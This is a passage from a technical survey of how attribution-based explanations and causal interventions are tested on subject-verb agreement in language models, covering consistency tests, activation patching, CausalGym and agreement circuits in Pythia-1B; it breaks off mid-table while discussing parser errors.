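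Ding and Koehn also had to isolate grammatical number from everything else that affects the next word. In their example, *At the polling station people* is followed by *vote*. *People* makes the verb plural, but *polling station* makes *vote* more likely than *sing*, so a faithful explanation of *vote* should highlight both. To isolate number, they used a probe. They replaced the model's final layer with a new one trained to output only "singular" or "plural", and left the rest of the model unchanged. Yin and Neubig later solved the same problem with a foil.

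The two solutions resemble each other mathematically. If h is the model's final vector, then

with a foil: preference for plural = (w_are − w_is) · h

with a probe: preference for plural = (u_plural − u_singular) · h

The columns w belong to the language model, while the weights u come from the extra training. So an explanation with a foil is about the model's own choice, and an explanation with a probe is about the choice a new layer makes from the model's final vector.

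This difference matters because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of its main objections to explaining models after training. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from agreement, in which a small transformer trained on template sentences did not need some of the structural information that could be read from its vectors to do the task. The risk is smaller for Ding and Koehn, because their probe reads the final vector from which the model computes its logits. But the probe may still give weight to parts of that vector that barely affect the choice between *are* and *is*.

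They ran the plausibility test on four datasets:

| Dataset | What must agree | Type of text | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | verb number | newspaper sentences | 1,448 |
| Syneval | verb number | template sentences | 6,280 |
| CoNLL-2012 | pronoun gender | passages from documents | 586 |
| Winobias | pronoun gender | template sentences | 1,000 |

Each template sentence has exactly one noun in the cue set and one in the attractor set, as in *the consultant that loves the parents*. Natural sentences often have more. The filters for natural text left only 1,448 cases from 49,168 sentences in the Penn Treebank, mostly because they excluded sentences where the subject came directly before the verb or all the attractors were far from it.

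### Consistency as a stand-in for faithfulness

No reference set of faithful explanations exists, so Ding and Koehn measured consistency. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should stay the same when a change does not affect how the model decides. They made two kinds of change.

For **input consistency**, they replaced the nouns in a template sentence with others of the same gender or number. For example, *The nun bought the son a gift because* becomes *The woman bought the boy a gift because*. They computed the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly from word to word.

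To measure **model consistency**, they kept the sentence and changed the model. They trained a network with fewer layers to imitate the original (distillation) and correlated the two networks' explanations.

The models, which had 154 to 247 million parameters, were an LSTM, a QRNN (a recurrent network that uses convolutions to run faster) and a 16-layer Transformer. The three explanation methods were gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input vectors 30 times and averages the resulting gradients. The table shows the results on Syneval. Plausibility is the share of all cases passed, and random scores would pass half of them. The correlations are for correct predictions.

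| Network | Method | Plausibility | Input consistency | Model consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | **0.95** | 0.48 | **0.45** |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.89 | **0.74** | 0.44 |
| QRNN | Gradient × input | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| QRNN | Integrated gradients | **0.80** | **0.45** | **0.32** |
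| Transformer | Gradient × input | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | **0.90** | **0.60** | **0.60** |
| Transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

On the LSTM, SmoothGrad was more plausible than integrated gradients but had much lower input consistency, meaning its explanations were less consistent when the nouns changed. Gradient × input did worse than random scores on plausibility, yet its input consistency was slightly higher than SmoothGrad's. Choosing among the three by plausibility alone would therefore have meant picking the one with the lowest input consistency. On the Transformer, however, SmoothGrad was best by all three measures, so the most plausible method can also be the most consistent.

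An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the QRNN predicted a feminine pronoun after *The grandmother examined the grandson for injuries because*. SmoothGrad correctly ranked *grandmother* above *grandson*, but the scores of the surrounding words changed when *sister* and *groom* replaced the two nouns. Gradient × input ranked the words in roughly the same order when *aunt* and *groom* replaced the original nouns, but its scores didn't fit a feminine prediction in either sentence.

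High consistency is not enough to establish that an explanation is faithful. An explanation that always highlighted the second word would have a perfect correlation in both consistency tests without using the model at all. It would even pass the plausibility test on the sentence about the grandmother.

Low consistency doesn't rule out faithfulness either. A network may rely heavily on *grandmother* and less on *sister*, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Distillation raises a similar doubt, because the smaller network learns to copy the larger one's outputs but may reach them differently. Madsen and colleagues point out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still lists both consistency tests as ways to assess faithfulness.

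Distillation that removed just one of the QRNN's four layers also raised the plausibility of integrated gradients on Syneval from 0.80 to 0.98, and their input consistency from 0.45 to 0.73. This matters to anyone who chooses a method on a small model and applies it to a larger one. Ding and Koehn also varied the Transformer's depth, width and number of attention heads and found no clear pattern. They recommend testing an explanation method on the exact model one wants to explain.

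### A singular noun that was not the subject

In one of their examples, a model may have been right for the wrong reason. The text is *The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery*, and the next verb is singular because its subject is *fact*. The distilled Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three explanation methods gave their highest score to *recovery*.

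This explanation passes Ding and Koehn's test, because *recovery* is singular and so belongs to the cue set, but it fails a test that counts only the subject as correct.

The three methods agree, which makes it more likely that the network used *recovery*. But all three multiply gradients by the input, so they could share a mistake. *Recovery* is also the last word, where attributions often put too much weight. A more direct test of whether the network used the subject would be to change *fact* to *facts* and check whether the network switches to a plural verb.

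Earlier studies that used probes assumed that a model which predicts the right number must be using the grammatical cue. Ding and Koehn conclude from this case that the assumption is unsafe, because a model may get *The fact ... is* right by relying on *recovery*.

### What the usual safeguards leave open

Researchers have several ways to make it more likely that the model used the marked word. The simplest is to **score only correct predictions**, because if the model chose the wrong form, the evidence token evidently did not determine its choice. Ferrando and colleagues found support for this in GPT-2 XL, where the evidence tokens added less to the logit difference when the model preferred the unacceptable word than when it was right. However, they measured this with ALTI-Logit, one of the methods under test, so the result assumes that ALTI-Logit is roughly faithful.

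This safeguard leaves in every case where the model is right for the wrong reason, such as when it uses *recovery*. It also discards wrong predictions that could be informative. Suppose that *keys* adds 1.0 to the logit of *are* relative to *is*, and *cabinet* subtracts 1.5, so the model wrongly prefers *is*. A faithful explanation of "*are* and not *is*" ranks *keys* first, and a faithful explanation of "*is* and not *are*" ranks *cabinet* first. Researchers can therefore score wrong predictions if they specify which choice they are explaining.

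The results on wrong predictions are much worse, though. Poerner and colleagues checked how often the top-scored word was a noun with the number the network predicted. For LRP on the GRU, the figure was 95% when the network was right and 58% when it was wrong. On the LSTM, it fell from 91% to 52%. The test can't show whether LRP explains mistakes badly or something other than a noun misled the networks.

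A model can't succeed on sentences with attractors by copying the nearest noun's number, but it can still succeed by copying the first noun's number or by using a quantifier. Attractors also influence models that mostly get agreement right. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) measured this with sentences like *The slogan on the posters were*. The plural *posters* made the ungrammatical *were* an estimated 2.4 bits less surprising, or about five times as probable.

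A faithful explanation should therefore give *posters* a substantial score, even where the model chooses *was*. If the method produces signed scores, that score should be negative and won't affect the ranking of *slogan*. Gradient norm scores are unsigned, so the method may rank *posters* above *slogan* and fail the test even though it correctly reflects how sensitive the model is to each word.

A more lenient approach is to **accept any noun with the predicted number**, as Poerner and colleagues do in their looser test. This allows for models that use *recovery* and not *fact*, but it still counts *few* as a miss, because *few* isn't a noun. It also makes the test easier to pass by accident:

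| What picks the word (LSTM, correct predictions) | Subject only | Any noun with the predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27% | 33% |
| Last word before the verb | 66% | 76% |
| LIMSSE | 67% | 82% |
| LRP | 86% | 91% |

When the verb is far from its subject, LIMSSE highlights singular nouns regardless of their role, which raises its score under the lenient rule. That higher score is justified if the network relies on nouns in the same way, but not if it follows the grammar.

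Finally, researchers can **write sentences without extra cues**. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* uses template sentences with one subject and any number of attractors, each randomly singular or plural, so no other noun reliably indicates the right verb. In three training runs, blocking a single attention link from the subject to the verb's position cut accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. In a fourth, part of the information took another route.

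This is strong evidence that the subject mattered, but the model had only two layers and was trained only on these sentences. A model trained on ordinary text could also have learned from *few*, *many* and *were*, and may have picked up habits that don't show up in clean test sentences. Even if a clean test shows that a method finds the subject when the subject is the only cue, it doesn't show which word the same model uses in a newspaper article.

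### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Yin and Neubig also tested explanations in a way that doesn't require a marked word. They showed people the beginning of a sentence, two possible next words and an explanation of GPT-2's choice, then asked which word GPT-2 preferred. If an explanation conveys something true about the model, it should help people guess correctly.

Ten graduate students in machine learning took part. Of the 20 word pairs, ten came from BLiMP and ten were ones that GPT-2 often confuses. Each student worked through ten pairs, with 40 sentences per pair, for a total of 4,000 answers. GPT-2 chose the correct word in half of the sentences, so a student who always picked the correct word would have scored 50%.

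| Explanation shown | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Students guessed correctly slightly more often with contrastive gradient × input than with the ordinary version, 65.6% against 64.0%. The difference is 13 answers out of 800 for each kind of explanation. Yin and Neubig report it as statistically significant, using a model that accounts for differences between students and between word pairs. A simple comparison of the two percentages would not distinguish the difference from chance, because its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points.

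The sentences that GPT-2 got wrong are the most revealing, since knowing English doesn't help students predict those answers. Even with the best explanations, the students guessed correctly only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They had little hope with some pairs, such as *son* and *brother*, because often nothing in the sentence favored either word. But if the explanations had clearly shown what misled GPT-2, the students should have anticipated more of its mistakes.

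The students called 65% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones, but their accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. They were right about 70% of the time when they found a contrastive explanation useful and less than 60% of the time when they didn't. This suggests they had some sense of which explanations helped, though some of the sentences whose explanations they found useful may have been easier.

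### Are plausible explanations more faithful?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for a direct relationship between plausibility and faithfulness. They used e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. People had marked the words that justify each answer.

For plausibility, they took the top-scored 20% of the tokens and measured the overlap with the marked words. For faithfulness, they kept the same 20%, removed or replaced everything else, and calculated how much of the model's original score remained:

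retained share = (score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

Their example is a film review that contains the phrase *a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie*. The model rates it positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input gets 0.50. If *gorgeous seductive* alone gets 0.72, the retained share is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that retain less than the explanation does.

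In GPT-2 and two models with 7 billion parameters, the correlation between overlap and win rate stayed between -0.04 and 0.04. On this evidence, explanations that matched people's choices were no more faithful than explanations that didn't. Each model had about 400 examples, enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 most of the time but possibly too few to detect a weaker one.

The study may also have missed a real relationship, because its measure of faithfulness depends on how the other tokens are treated. For attention weights in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the win rate on e-SNLI was 86% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens and 43% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. A measure this unstable will tend to correlate weakly even with measures it is related to. Sun argues more generally that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and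 that their conclusions vary between tasks and models.

GPT-2 also seems to have been guessing. In a separate check of different prompts, it answered 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI questions correctly, about what random guessing among the three possible answers would give. The marked words justify the correct answer, so there is little reason to expect them to matter to a model that cannot do the task.

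Plausibility and faithfulness may be more closely related for agreement than for e-SNLI, because models usually get agreement right and the marked word is often the strongest cue in the sentence. Testing this requires a measure of faithfulness that works for agreement.

Madsen and colleagues propose two conditions for such a measure. The attribution scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model or its input, and the model's training must have prepared it for that kind of intervention. Deleting *keys* from *The keys to the cabinet* fails the second condition for most models, because their training text rarely had words missing. Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, was trained on text with masked words, so masking a word gives it a familiar kind of input.

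For other models, changing *keys* to *key* is a better intervention because *The key to the cabinet* is ordinary English. But most attribution scores estimate the effect of removing a word or slightly altering its vector, not of changing its grammatical number. A method could rank *keys* as the top contributor to the prediction and still poorly estimate the effect of replacing it with *key*.

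## Can changing a model's internal activity show how it handles agreement?

Changing *keys* to *key* can show whether a model uses the subject's number to choose a verb, but not how that information gets from the noun to the verb. To trace it, researchers alter the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence. These causal interventions rely less on grammar than an attribution test does. Researchers use grammar to choose two inputs that differ only in number, and the model's response shows whether the altered part of the model matters.

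### Copying plural activity into a singular sentence

Take the inputs *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinet*. A basic intervention has three steps:

1. Run the model on the plural input (the source) and save the output of one component, such as an attention head or a single neuron.
2. Run the model on the singular input (the base), but overwrite that component's output with the saved one.
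3. Let the model finish, and compare its preference between *is* and *are* with its preference in an ordinary run on the base.

This is activation patching, and the patching of gender cues in BERT and GPT-2 was one form of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of a component as

effect = m(base, with the component set to its source value) − m(base)

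where m is a preference such as log P(are) − log P(is). Suppose m is −3 for the singular input and 2 for the plural one. If copying one head's output raises m from −3 to 1, the model now prefers *are*, and that head accounts for 4 of the 5 points between the two sentences. If m stays at −3, the head doesn't matter for this pair, or other heads make up for the change.

Both inputs contain *cabinet*, so the attractor can't cause a difference between them. But some interventions are bound to work. Copying the vector of *keys* before the first layer is the same as changing the word, and copying the vector at *cabinet* after the last layer copies the prediction. The informative results come from the layers in between and from components that carry only part of the information.

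### A benchmark of 29 contrasts

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark for methods that look for such information. It has 29 tasks, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of grammatical tests. Four tasks concern agreement. The others cover reflexives and negative polarity items, garden-path sentences (which at first mislead readers about their structure), clause structure and long-distance dependencies.

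*CausalGym* uses sentences from SyntaxGym rather than the larger BLiMP because an intervention needs two acceptable sentences with different beginnings. The two sentences of a BLiMP pair often begin identically, so there is no difference in the model's internal activity to copy from one to the other. In one *CausalGym* pair, *The author near the senators* calls for *is*, and *The authors near the senators* calls for *are*.

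The methods look for a direction in the model's vectors that represents a feature such as number. To test a direction a, which has length 1, one swaps only the part of the vector that lies along it:

new vector = base vector + (source vector · a − base vector · a) a

If the base vector is (2, 5), the source vector is (−1, 4) and a is (1, 0), the new vector is (−1, 5). Its first entry comes from the source and its second from the base.

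Arora, Jurafsky and Potts compared seven ways to choose the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction so that the swap makes the model give the source's answer. A linear probe learns to tell the two kinds of input apart, and its weights serve as the direction. Difference in means subtracts the average vector for one kind of input from the average for the other. The remaining methods are linear discriminant analysis, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and a random direction. Only DAS uses the model's predictions during training.

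The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap changes the odds. If *is* was four times as probable as *are* before the swap, and *are* is twice as probable as *is* afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 8 and the score is about 2.1. At each layer, the benchmark takes the score from the position in the sentence where the swap has the largest effect, then averages these scores over the layers.

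The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. The last column shows the effect of replacing the whole vector instead of one direction.

| Task | DAS | Linear probe | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 5.81 | 4.78 | 4.91 |
| *No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has* (ever / never) | 14.09 | 7.14 | 7.00 |
| *While the students dressed*, with or without a comma, *the comedian who told bad jokes* (was / for) | 22.09 | 2.08 | 3.20 |
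| Average of all 29 tasks | 10.74 | 3.66 | 4.23 |

DAS had the largest average effect in all nine models, which ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The last column is a reason for caution. Replacing the whole vector copies everything the source sentence had at that point, yet changing a single direction had seven times the effect on the garden-path task. The extra effect must come from a combination of values that occurs in neither sentence, so it may reveal little about how the model normally works. The extra effect is small for agreement.

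The problem is clearest in the smallest model, which got only 38% of the *ever* pairs right. Replacing the whole vector moved its log odds by 0.10, but changing the vector only along the direction that DAS found moved them by 5.50.

### Control tasks

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts used control tasks to check whether a method was creating a behavior in the model instead of finding one already there. A control task keeps the inputs but replaces the right answers with unrelated words. In the pronoun task, for example, *he* becomes *dog* and *she* becomes *give*. No model should have a mechanism that connects *John* with *dog*, so a method that can make the model answer *dog* is creating that behavior. The researchers subtracted the effect on the control task from the effect on the real one and called the result selectivity.

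This correction removed DAS's lead. In Pythia-1B, DAS had an average selectivity of 3.34 and the probe had 4.24. The probe also scored higher in the other five models with at least 160 million parameters. On agreement across a prepositional phrase, DAS scored 4.74 and the probe scored 6.26.

The probe's score on this task rose after the subtraction, so at some layers its swap must have pushed the control words in the wrong direction. *Give* is a plural verb form, so these control labels are not quite arbitrary for agreement. A noun or an adverb would have been safer.

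DAS also found effects in an untrained model whose weights were still random. Changing the verb by intervening on a direction therefore doesn't prove that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

Interventions can also show where information goes. One task compares *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed*, which can continue with *any*, with the same sentence beginning with *The*. Unlike Yin and Neubig's rule, which marks *even*, this pair varies a word that actually licenses *any*. In Pythia-1B, the information that the subject was negative appeared at *that* in the early layers, at *has* in the middle layers and at *landed* in the later ones. An input attribution that ranked *No* first would correctly identify the source of the information but omit this route.

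### Necessity and sufficiency

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tracked agreement during the training of Pythia-1B and ten copies of a 410-million-parameter model. Most of their sentences are like *The guard near the doctors*. They used 400 minimal pairs to find the relevant components and another 192 to test them.

Their basic measure is the agreement gap, the average log ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms:

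G = average of log [P(verb that fits the base) / P(verb that fits the source)]

G should be positive when the model reads the base sentence and negative when it reads the source. They write these two values as G_b and G_s, and define two further measures for any component or group of components:

necessity = (G_b − G_avg) / G_b

sufficiency = (G_b − G_copy) / (G_b − G_s)

G_avg is the gap on the base sentence after replacing the component's activity with its average over many sentences, and G_copy is the gap after replacing it with the component's activity on the source sentence. A component is fully necessary if averaging its activity removes the preference, and fully sufficient if copying its activity from the source sentence has the same effect as changing the noun.

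In the finished Pythia-1B, the gap G_b is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Averaging the most important attention head lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Copying the head's activity from the source sentence lowers the gap to −1.25. Since G_s is −3.48, the head's sufficiency is 4.73 / 6.96, or 68%. When G_b and G_s are equal and opposite, as they are here, a sufficiency of 50% means that the model has no average preference left, and anything higher means that its average preference has flipped.

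### The same behavior through different heads

Early in training, the models always preferred singular verbs. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000. At that step, it got both sentences right in 99.0% of the pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. The finished model's errors came from sentences with an attractor. The average gap changed little, from 3.21 to 3.48.

After step 2,000, the handling of agreement moved between components, although a test of the model's answers would suggest that little changed. In the table, head 15.7 is head 7 in layer 15, counting from 0, and each head's figure is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The last column gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject's position needed to reach 50% on both measures.

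| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

The two heads in the last layer handled agreement at first, and head 13.7 gradually took over. The number of neurons fell sharply, although not steadily. Yao and colleagues also found that individual neurons switched from affecting the verb through head 15.7 to doing so mostly through head 13.7.

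The smaller models varied too. In six of the ten copies, the leading head at the end of training differed from the one at step 2,000. The final leading head scored 88% in one copy and 32% in another, so some models depended on a single head far more than others.

One copy went through a disturbance late in training. Before the disturbance, 12 neurons were enough to reach the 50% threshold. By the end of training it took 30, none of them from the original 12. The copy could still make verbs agree.

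### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues assembled a small circuit of 18 neurons and attention head 13.7 for the finished Pythia-1B. They started with 21 neurons, chosen partly by an attribution method and partly by hand, and removed three that made little difference.

Ten of the neurons act at the subject's position and respond to plural nouns. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on other words. The model therefore seems to treat singular as the default and to signal only the plural. Head 13.7 carries this signal to the position where the model predicts the verb.

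The other eight neurons act at that last position, where three favor the correct verb form and five work against it. Averaging those five widens the agreement gap by about 25%. A faithful explanation of the correct verb should therefore give some parts of the circuit negative scores.

The signal occupies very little of the head's output, which has 256 dimensions at each position. DAS found a single direction with 71% necessity and 71% sufficiency, while the other 255 dimensions scored slightly below zero. *CausalGym* gives reason to be wary of DAS, but this direction had barely more effect than the whole head, so there is little sign that the effect is artificial.

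The full circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Yao and colleagues then tested it on other constructions:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| *The guard near the doctors* | 78% | 83% |
| *The guard that liked the doctor* | 86% | 89% |
| *The guard that the doctor liked* | 76% | 80% |
| *The guard* | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from WikiText | 73% | 82% |

WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and its sentences include *The origins of Imagism are*. For each sentence, the researchers wrote a counterpart with the opposite grammatical number, such as *The origin of Imagism is*. The circuit also worked with new nouns (82% sufficiency), new verbs (85%), and added adjectives or introductory phrases (81% to 88%).

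The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb, although linguists would apply the same agreement rule with or without the adverb. After *The guard near the doctors often*, sufficiency dropped to 42%, so copying the circuit's activity no longer reversed the average preference. The model still handled these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70. Other components must therefore contribute, perhaps because the eight neurons at the last position respond only when the preceding word is a noun.

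Yao and colleagues don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism. It leaves out head 15.2, which still contributes, and the neurons at the preposition, although head 13.7 also takes number information from there. Copying only what the head read from the subject's position had about twice the effect of copying only what it read from the preposition's (0.38 against 0.18). By the end of training, then, the vector at *near* contained information about whether *guard* was singular. An explanation that credited *near* would be right about where the head found that information but wrong about which word it came from.

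### One rule, several mechanisms

Pythia-1B follows the same rule and gives nearly the same answers at training steps 2,000 and 143,000. An input attribution that ranks *guard* first could be faithful at both steps. But the claim that head 15.7 carries the subject's number is largely true at step 2,000 and false at step 143,000.

Linguistic evidence can't settle a claim about which components of a model handle agreement, because the grammatical rule only requires the verb to match the subject in number. A model can meet that requirement with one attention head or three, and with 12 neurons or 30 different ones. Grammar can rule out a proposed mechanism that would produce the wrong verb, but choosing among mechanisms that all produce the right one requires intervening on the same model at the same stage of training that the claim describes.

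Conversely, several languages might share one mechanism despite their different verb endings. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) tests this by patching every attention head on agreement in each language, then correlating the languages' maps of important heads within the same model.

### Features or neurons

Mechanisms also look different depending on the units a researcher chooses. Marks and colleagues argue that neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

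vector = sum of (activation of feature i × direction of feature i) + constant + error

They looked for circuits of these features in Pythia-70M, with pairs from four agreement constructions. To evaluate a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and computed

recovered share = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the preference when every component has its average value. Papers on circuits call this share faithfulness. The term is narrower there, because it measures how much of a preference a set of components can reproduce. They also measure completeness by applying the same formula to everything outside the circuit, where the ideal result is 0.

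Fewer than 100 nodes, mostly features, recovered more than half of the preference, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to recover half. For agreement across a relative clause, as in *The athlete that the managers like*, Marks and colleagues found two pathways. One detects the subject's number and promotes the matching verb forms. The other also detects the number, but moves it to the end of the clause before promoting those forms, using features that respond to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. The circuit behind this description had only 86 nodes and recovered 21% of the preference, so the larger part could work in another way.

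Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons had seemed weak largely because of the method used to study them. An MLP expands a vector into many hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result. Earlier comparisons measured neurons after the compression. Measuring them before the compression made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With both this change and a better attribution method, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the agreement preference almost perfectly, and the rest of the model retained almost none of it. Circuits built from features were no longer clearly smaller than those built from neurons.

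Features may still be easier for people to understand. Marks and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained to recognize people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read descriptions of the features in its circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. The descriptions were accurate enough to predict the effect of removing the features, which a match with expectations alone could not have shown.

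### Checking attributions against interventions

Patching every neuron separately is slow. Pythia-1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons at each position, and Yao and colleagues needed one or two seconds to test a component on their evaluation set. Testing all the neurons at one position would take a day and a half to three days. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) · gradient

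The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the estimate can be poor. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP outperformed gradient × input when Arras and colleagues used both to rank input words.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects of actual patching instead of with a grammatical rule. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the estimates' correlation with the actual effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

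Their evidence on agreement is less direct. They used RelP to find feature circuits in Pythia-70M and recovered about as much of the preference as with integrated gradients. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten steps. They didn't compare RelP's scores on agreement with the effects of patching each component. Yao and colleagues used RelP only to propose neurons, then measured necessity and sufficiency by intervention. This is sensible because an error in RelP's scores may cause them to miss a neuron but can't make an irrelevant one look important.

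*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found a much weaker match with interventions. SHAP averages each input's contribution over different combinations of the other inputs. The study concerns sentiment in film reviews, not grammar. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier on the sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small and scored the features with three methods. They then changed each feature and measured GPT-2's preference for *wonderful* over *awful*.

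The three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But they correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and they couldn't reliably predict the direction of the effects. This weakens any argument that an explanation must be right because several methods produce it, including in Ding and Koehn's case, where three methods all pointed to *recovery*.

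However, part of the mismatch may come from the experiment's design. The attributions explain the added classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own preference. If the classifier relies on features that GPT-2 barely uses, even a perfect explanation of the classifier would correlate poorly with the effects on GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 minimal pairs, either by deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence or by adding a clause with sentiment to a neutral sentence. They measured how often a feature that had changed ranked above one that hadn't; a random ranking would score 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction about equally often in both cases.

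A neuron's inactivity may also matter for agreement. In Pythia-1B, the plural neurons are nearly inactive when the subject is singular. A method that multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient will therefore attribute almost none of the prediction of *is* to these neurons, although raising their activity could change the verb to *are*. Comparing the singular sentence with its plural counterpart reveals their role.

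### Unnatural activity

An intervention can mislead by putting the model in a state that no sentence would produce. The layer 5 neuron, for example, averages 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.10 on singular ones. If half the nouns are plural, setting the neuron to its overall average gives it a value of about 1.6, which is typical of neither. Setting it to zero isn't neutral either, because zero is close to its average for singular nouns.

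Copying activity from a source sentence gives each component a value it had on that sentence, but those values may never have occurred together with the rest of the model's activity. For example, the copied activity of an attention head may encode a plural subject while the rest of the model encodes a singular one.

Yao and colleagues encountered a related problem in the first layer's MLP. Averaging its output at the subject's position cut the probability of the correct verb by more than half, while doing the same in layer 5 had almost no effect. They excluded the first layer from the circuit and suggest that it may build the number information that later layers carry. Averaging this layer could instead damage the representation of the noun in general. The high necessity and sufficiency figures therefore apply to the circuit after the first layer and don't show how the model recognizes a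 plural noun.

They also tested the neurons left out of the circuit. In the layers and positions that the circuit covers, they replaced the activity of all these neurons with activity from sentences of the opposite number. The average gap went from 3.48 to 3.54, so these neurons had little influence on the choice of verb.

### Choosing the contrast in advance

Minimal pairs for interventions usually come from templates, which avoid the need for a parser. Yao and colleagues' main templates use 16 nouns for people and six verb forms, all of them single tokens. Using single tokens makes the two sentences easy to align but excludes subjects that the tokenizer splits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verb forms, so its results don't depend on *is* and *are* alone. It still uses templated inputs, such as *The song the ministers admire*.

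Natural sentences are harder to turn into clean pairs. The WikiText items include *The method and timing of mowing is*, paired with *The methods and timing of mowing are*. Many speakers would use *are* in both because the subject joins two nouns. One doubtful pair in 80 hardly affects the results, but hand-written pairs can still contain errors. Changing only the noun in *Many people have* gives the ungrammatical *Many person*, while changing the input to *One person* removes two plural cues at once.

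A pair of sentences also shows only the effect of what differs between them. In Ding and Koehn's sentence about *fact* and *recovery*, changing *fact* to *facts* tests only the subject. To find out whether the model uses *recovery*, a researcher has to suspect that it matters and vary it too.

Arora, Wu and colleagues scored neurons on single sentences, without counterparts, and still found small circuits. But they still had to specify the two competing verb forms to measure the model's preference. Marks and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to find thousands of behaviors, then built a circuit for each without choosing any contrast. No grammatical rule defines these behaviors in advance, so people have to work out what each one is from the features in its circuit.

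## How do parsers and other language tools put errors into the evidence?

In most agreement tests, software marked the evidence tokens. Yin and Neubig say such software has "fairly high but not perfect accuracy". If the software marks the wrong word, a faithful explanation can fail the test and an unfaithful one can pass.

### One sentence through the software

In the made-up sentence *When the office closes, the keys to the cabinet aren't available*, the model is given everything before *aren't*, the foil is *isn't*, and the evidence token should be *keys*. The software needs five steps to find *keys*, and each can go wrong.

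| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text into words | *aren't* becomes *are* and *n't* | a typing error leaves *thekeys* as one word |
| Tag parts of speech | *keys* is a noun | *keys* is a verb, as in *she keys in the code* |
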